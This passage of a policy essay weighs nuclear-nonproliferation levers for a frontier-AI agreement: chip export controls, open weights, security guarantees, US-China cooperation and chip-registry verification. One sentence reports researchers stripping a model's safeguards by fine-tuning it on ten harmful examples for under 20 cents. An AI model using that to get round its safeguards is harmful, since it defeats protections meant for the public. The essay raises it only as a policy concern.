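A treaty would therefore start with a lever that Washington has already used for other purposes. American export controls govern how many chips a buyer gets and who may use them, but hardly touch how the buyer develops AI. Belfield would build his agreement on these controls, but they target China, which would have to help enforce any worldwide agreement. Repeated threats also weaken the lever, because a buyer that expects to lose its supply has a reason to develop its own. Japan's planners wanted breeder reactors partly for that reason.

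The November rule gives a better idea of how access to chips might influence smaller states. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower trade status for countries that tolerate evasion. Similarly, a 1978 American law made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, but it gave existing customers about two years to comply, while the November rule gives them 90 days. The threat also costs sellers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

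### Models that a supplier cannot take back

An agreement could also offer finished AI systems. A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A company can keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can make the model "open-weight" by publishing the file for anyone to download.

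| Benefit | What a supplier can withdraw from a violator |
|---|---|
| A model used over the internet | All access, at once |
| Rented computing power | All access, at once |
| Chips already delivered | Future supplies, but the old chips keep working |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing |

Some researchers want to make chips revocable too. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence, but they say many such hardware mechanisms are not ready. For now the United States relies on law. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

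Verdier's formula, which he did not apply to AI, measures what a supplier loses by offering a reward it cannot take back. In the earlier example, a caught cheat has to lose 12. If the reward for joining is worth 6 and the supplier can withdraw it, a further penalty of 6 is enough. If the reward is a file of model weights, the cheat keeps it, so the penalty has to be 12.

Rival suppliers weaken the offer further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American systems, although American export controls restricted its access to chips. Gomes argues that no single government can contain weights once they circulate, because they are so easy to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers keep publishing models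 close to their best, a state that refuses to join an American-led agreement would, at worst, have to use models somewhat more than seven months behind the American ones. Argentina accepted a higher price for a German reactor to avoid full-scope safeguards.

The threat to cut a country off from American models has the same weakness. Gomes expects users who lose access to move to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, so inspectors would see less than before. The November rule also removed the separate category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in US export rules.

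A state that downloads an open-weight model still depends on suppliers for the chips to run it at scale and for the means to train the next one. Gomes stresses that most countries depend on others for training. Chips and rented computing would therefore make a stronger offer than models, at least to a government that wants its own AI industry.

Help with peaceful uses can also spread dangerous capabilities, as Fuhrmann argued about nuclear reactors. Open-weight AI models make this easy. Researchers cited by Gomes removed a model's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Belfield wants an international agency that both shares benefits and monitors compliance, as the IAEA does. If the agency provided AI as a supervised service, it could watch for misuse and cut off violators. Many poorer countries might value that less than weights they could run themselves,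 because the same control would let a foreign provider read their data or cut off their access.

### Protection from AI-enabled attack

A security guarantee for AI would be a promise to defend a state against attacks that use AI, such as an automated campaign against its banks or power grid. Scher and colleagues mention security among the benefits that could attract states to the agreement they propose. The United States and China are the obvious candidates to make such a promise, since they lead in AI and have the forces to retaliate. In the United States, however, private companies own the best systems, so a president would need their help.

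American and Soviet allies joined the NPT faster than other states, though the data cannot separate the possible reasons. Client states seem to have judged their patron's promise to defend them largely by the troops it stationed on their soil. An AI guarantee has no equivalent of those troops, because an attack on a client's computers would kill no American soldiers and so would not draw the United States in as an invasion of South Korea would.

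A second difficulty is that the client may not know for weeks who attacked it, and the attacker might be a criminal group using downloaded model weights. A patron cannot deter an attacker it cannot identify, so a promise of retaliation would be most believable against large attacks by a known government and least believable against the small, deniable attacks that clients are more likely to suffer.

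Protection would also remove less of the motive for building AI than it did for building nuclear weapons. A state that felt safe under the American nuclear umbrella had little other use for a bomb, but AI has commercial and scientific uses that protection would not replace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that several critics make this point about nuclear models for AI. A guarantee also would not cover loss of control, the danger that Scher and colleagues fear most, because a patron that lost control of its own AI system could not protect a client from it.

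The promise would be most credible to states that already have a defence treaty with the United States and host American forces, such as Japan, South Korea and some NATO members. Washington could tell them that it would treat a severe AI-enabled attack like an armed one. The promise would be far less credible to Brazil or Indonesia, which the November rule lists as places where chips are likely to be diverted. Even among allies, Germans and Japanese who already doubt the nuclear guarantee would probably doubt this promise too.

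Help with defence might be worth more than a threat to retaliate. A patron could use its best systems to find flaws in a client's networks, share warnings and help repair the damage after an attack. The client could judge this help in peacetime, whereas it can test a nuclear promise only in a war. But the patron would learn the client's weaknesses. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex technology required great trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

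Lanoszka's objection would also apply to threats to withdraw such help, because a client that feared losing its cyber-defence would have more reason to develop powerful AI of its own.

### Joint pressure by the United States and China

Coe and Vaynman did not apply their theory of collusion to AI, but its conditions offer a test of whether the United States and China could jointly pressure other states.

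| Condition | The superpowers by the late 1960s | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect to be worse off if others get the technology | Largely, after France and China built bombs | Doubtful, since both want to sell AI abroad |
| Few other states are determined to get it | Yes | Many want AI, but few can train frontier systems |
| Each can see whether the other is cheating | Fairly well, by satellite | Data centres are visible, research is not |
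| Each has leverage where the other lacks it | Yes, through rival blocs | Partly, through chips on one side and open weights on the other |

The second condition is the most favourable. On the 2025 figures, countries other than the United States and China together had only about a tenth of the world's GPU-cluster performance. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause not enforced in other countries would probably last a couple of years. The two countries would then have to press fairly few others.

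The first condition is the most doubtful. Moscow and Washington had each seen an ally become harder to manage once it had nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has yet had a comparable experience with a third country's AI, and each wants to win customers from the other. In the earlier payoff table, sheltering a state that the rival is pressing had a payoff of 5 in a single year, compared with 3 for cooperating. A Chinese developer that supplied a country under American pressure would get something like the higher payoff.

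US-China relations have improved on the surface. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi promoted cooperation on AI just before they met again in November (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish these guardrails and discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without defining it. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders thought humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

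These are statements of principle, and the two governments did not settle the disputes that affect the levers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among them. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and political changes in Washington to test the détente.

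The 1966 bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union over NATO's nuclear arrangements is a useful comparison because each side gave up something it valued. In a similar AI bargain, Washington might relax chip controls in return for Chinese limits on publishing the most capable model weights. Neither government has made such a trade, so US-Chinese relations look more like US-Soviet relations in 1963, when the two sides had agreed a test ban but still disagreed about a shared NATO fleet.

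Another obstacle is that China is behind the United States in AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They say the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a wide agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean. A Chinese leader could easily see a treaty that froze a seven-month American lead as another Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues expect the reverse problem in Washington, and list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

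The Kalahari case suggests a less demanding form of cooperation, in which one side supplies intelligence and the other the leverage. If either government discovered a dangerous project in a third country, it could warn the other through the new safety channel. Neither would have to act against a country it wanted to protect unless the project was there.

### Domestic coalitions and norms

Solingen argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons. With AI, leaders who promise growth have a reason to want more of the technology, because frontier AI attracts investment. An AI agreement would also limit the chips and services that some of the world's most valuable companies sell, whereas no large industry in Japan or West Germany made its money from nuclear weapons.

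West Germany's nuclear industry went from opposing the treaty to supporting it once staying out threatened its business. AI companies might change sides in the same way if an agreement guaranteed them chips and customers that outsiders could not get. Belfield applies the idea to individual firms, which would have to accept oversight before they could gather enough chips for a frontier system. A worldwide halt would offer such companies much less, because it would close the business they want to enter.

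Changes of leader led West Germany to sign the treaty sooner and Japan to ratify it sooner, and American AI policy may depend as much on individuals. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over foreign chip sales. The Commerce Department's export office issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, according to a BIS press release (2026). Different officials might use the same powers for a safety agreement, or abandon them.

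Brandt and Miki could act quickly because negotiators had already settled much of the text. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an AI agreement does not exist, and they offer their draft so that leaders who decide to act will also have a text ready.

A norm against frontier AI would be harder to establish than the one against nuclear weapons. Governments can usually tell whether a country has tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for R1. They expect better methods to make systems trained within any fixed limit steadily more capable, so the limit would have to change, and it is hard to shame a government for exceeding a limit that keeps changing. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has shown the public that danger as plainly as Hiroshima showed the danger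 of the bomb.

States might adopt a narrower rule sooner. The principle that Trump and Xi endorsed on military decisions is easy to state and requires little of them now, much as Undén's 1961 proposal at the United Nations required little of Sweden. Public opinion could support a broader rule. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. Finke thinks support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that most countries have little polling.

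Exit terms could also win over doubters. The NPT's withdrawal clause helped Japanese officials argue for ratification, and its 25-year term met a German demand. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Members would also have a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, and the remaining members would need time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

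### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. Hatz collects their main objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon; it is digital and hard to detect; private companies do most of the development; experts disagree about the risks; and nobody can predict how fast it will change.

Their objection about speed may be the most damaging to an agreement that relies on bargaining. Japan took more than six years to ratify the NPT after signing it, and South Korea took nearly seven. If an AI agreement took that long, the frontier would advance by roughly ten times the present gap between American and Chinese models. Their objection about private companies matters too, since a patron that promises access to a model must be able to make its owner provide it. Belfield argues that frontier training is so expensive that only five to ten companies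 can do it, which makes this objection less serious as long as the cost stays high.

Hatz accepts the differences between nuclear weapons and AI but thinks the critics misunderstand what the comparison is for. Her review argues that most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use it to describe rivalry and deterrence precisely, to anticipate failures like that of the Baruch Plan, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

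That defence applies better to some levers than to others. Rewards lose their force when outsiders can buy the same goods, and this lesson should carry over to AI because it depends on how markets work. The lesson that allies with American troops need fewer bombs of their own carries over poorly, since it depends on what a bomb does. Hatz also reports the criticism, which applies equally to nuclear and AI suppliers, that a club of advanced states risks deepening the divide between those with the technology and those without.

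### Detecting a secret project

IAEA inspectors count kilograms of uranium and plutonium, while inspectors for an AI agreement would mostly count chips. Belfield proposes to begin by giving every advanced chip a unique number and keeping a registry of owners, then to add random audits. He also describes how an auditor might check for unreported training runs by sending a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with such a run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

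Scher and colleagues would go further and ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The American rule of November applies only from roughly 760, and only to computing for firms from embargoed countries, so existing controls fall far short of what their agreement needs. They would find existing chips through customs and sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which needs far less equipment, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

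The record of chip controls so far is discouraging. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. American prosecutors have broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling on 3 December 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention", and this has already happened with the chip controls.

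In Verdier's model, deterring cheating requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. In an invented AI example, a government would gain 10 by secretly training a system above the agreed limit. Membership gives it chips, cloud computing and shared models worth 12, all of which it would lose if caught. It is willing to join because 12 is more than 10. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a secret run on registered chips, and a 5 per cent chance if the chips are smuggled.

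| Secret training run | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter it | Penalty needed beyond the lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered chips, four months | 59% | 17 | 5 |
| Registered chips, two months | 36% | 28 | 16 |
| Smuggled chips, four months | 19% | 54 | 42 |
| Smuggled chips, two months | 10% | 103 | 91 |

The same reward persuades the government to join in every row, but in the bottom row it will cheat unless it fears a penalty nine times as large as its gain. Better algorithms can move a state down the table by shortening the training run, even without smuggling. Nuclear technology changed more slowly, and inspectors could sometimes detect cheating years later, as the IAEA did when North Korea's plutonium did not match its waste. A finished training run might leave little physical trace apart from the weights, which fit on a few disks.

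The gain of 10 is probably the least reliable of these numbers. A government that expected lasting dominance from superintelligence might put it at 100. It would then not join for a reward of 12, and no ordinary sanction would deter it from cheating. For such cases, Scher and colleagues propose that members disrupt a forbidden project if other pressure fails. Israel and the United States have already disrupted Iran's nuclear plants in a similar way.

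Timing matters for chips as it did for plutonium. South Korea's reprocessing was easier to stop because it had not yet begun. A registry that covered only new chips would miss those already in China, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 1.5 gigawatts. Finke describes the data centres used for current frontier training as gigawatt-scale, so these chips could be enough for a frontier run if their owners could link them together.
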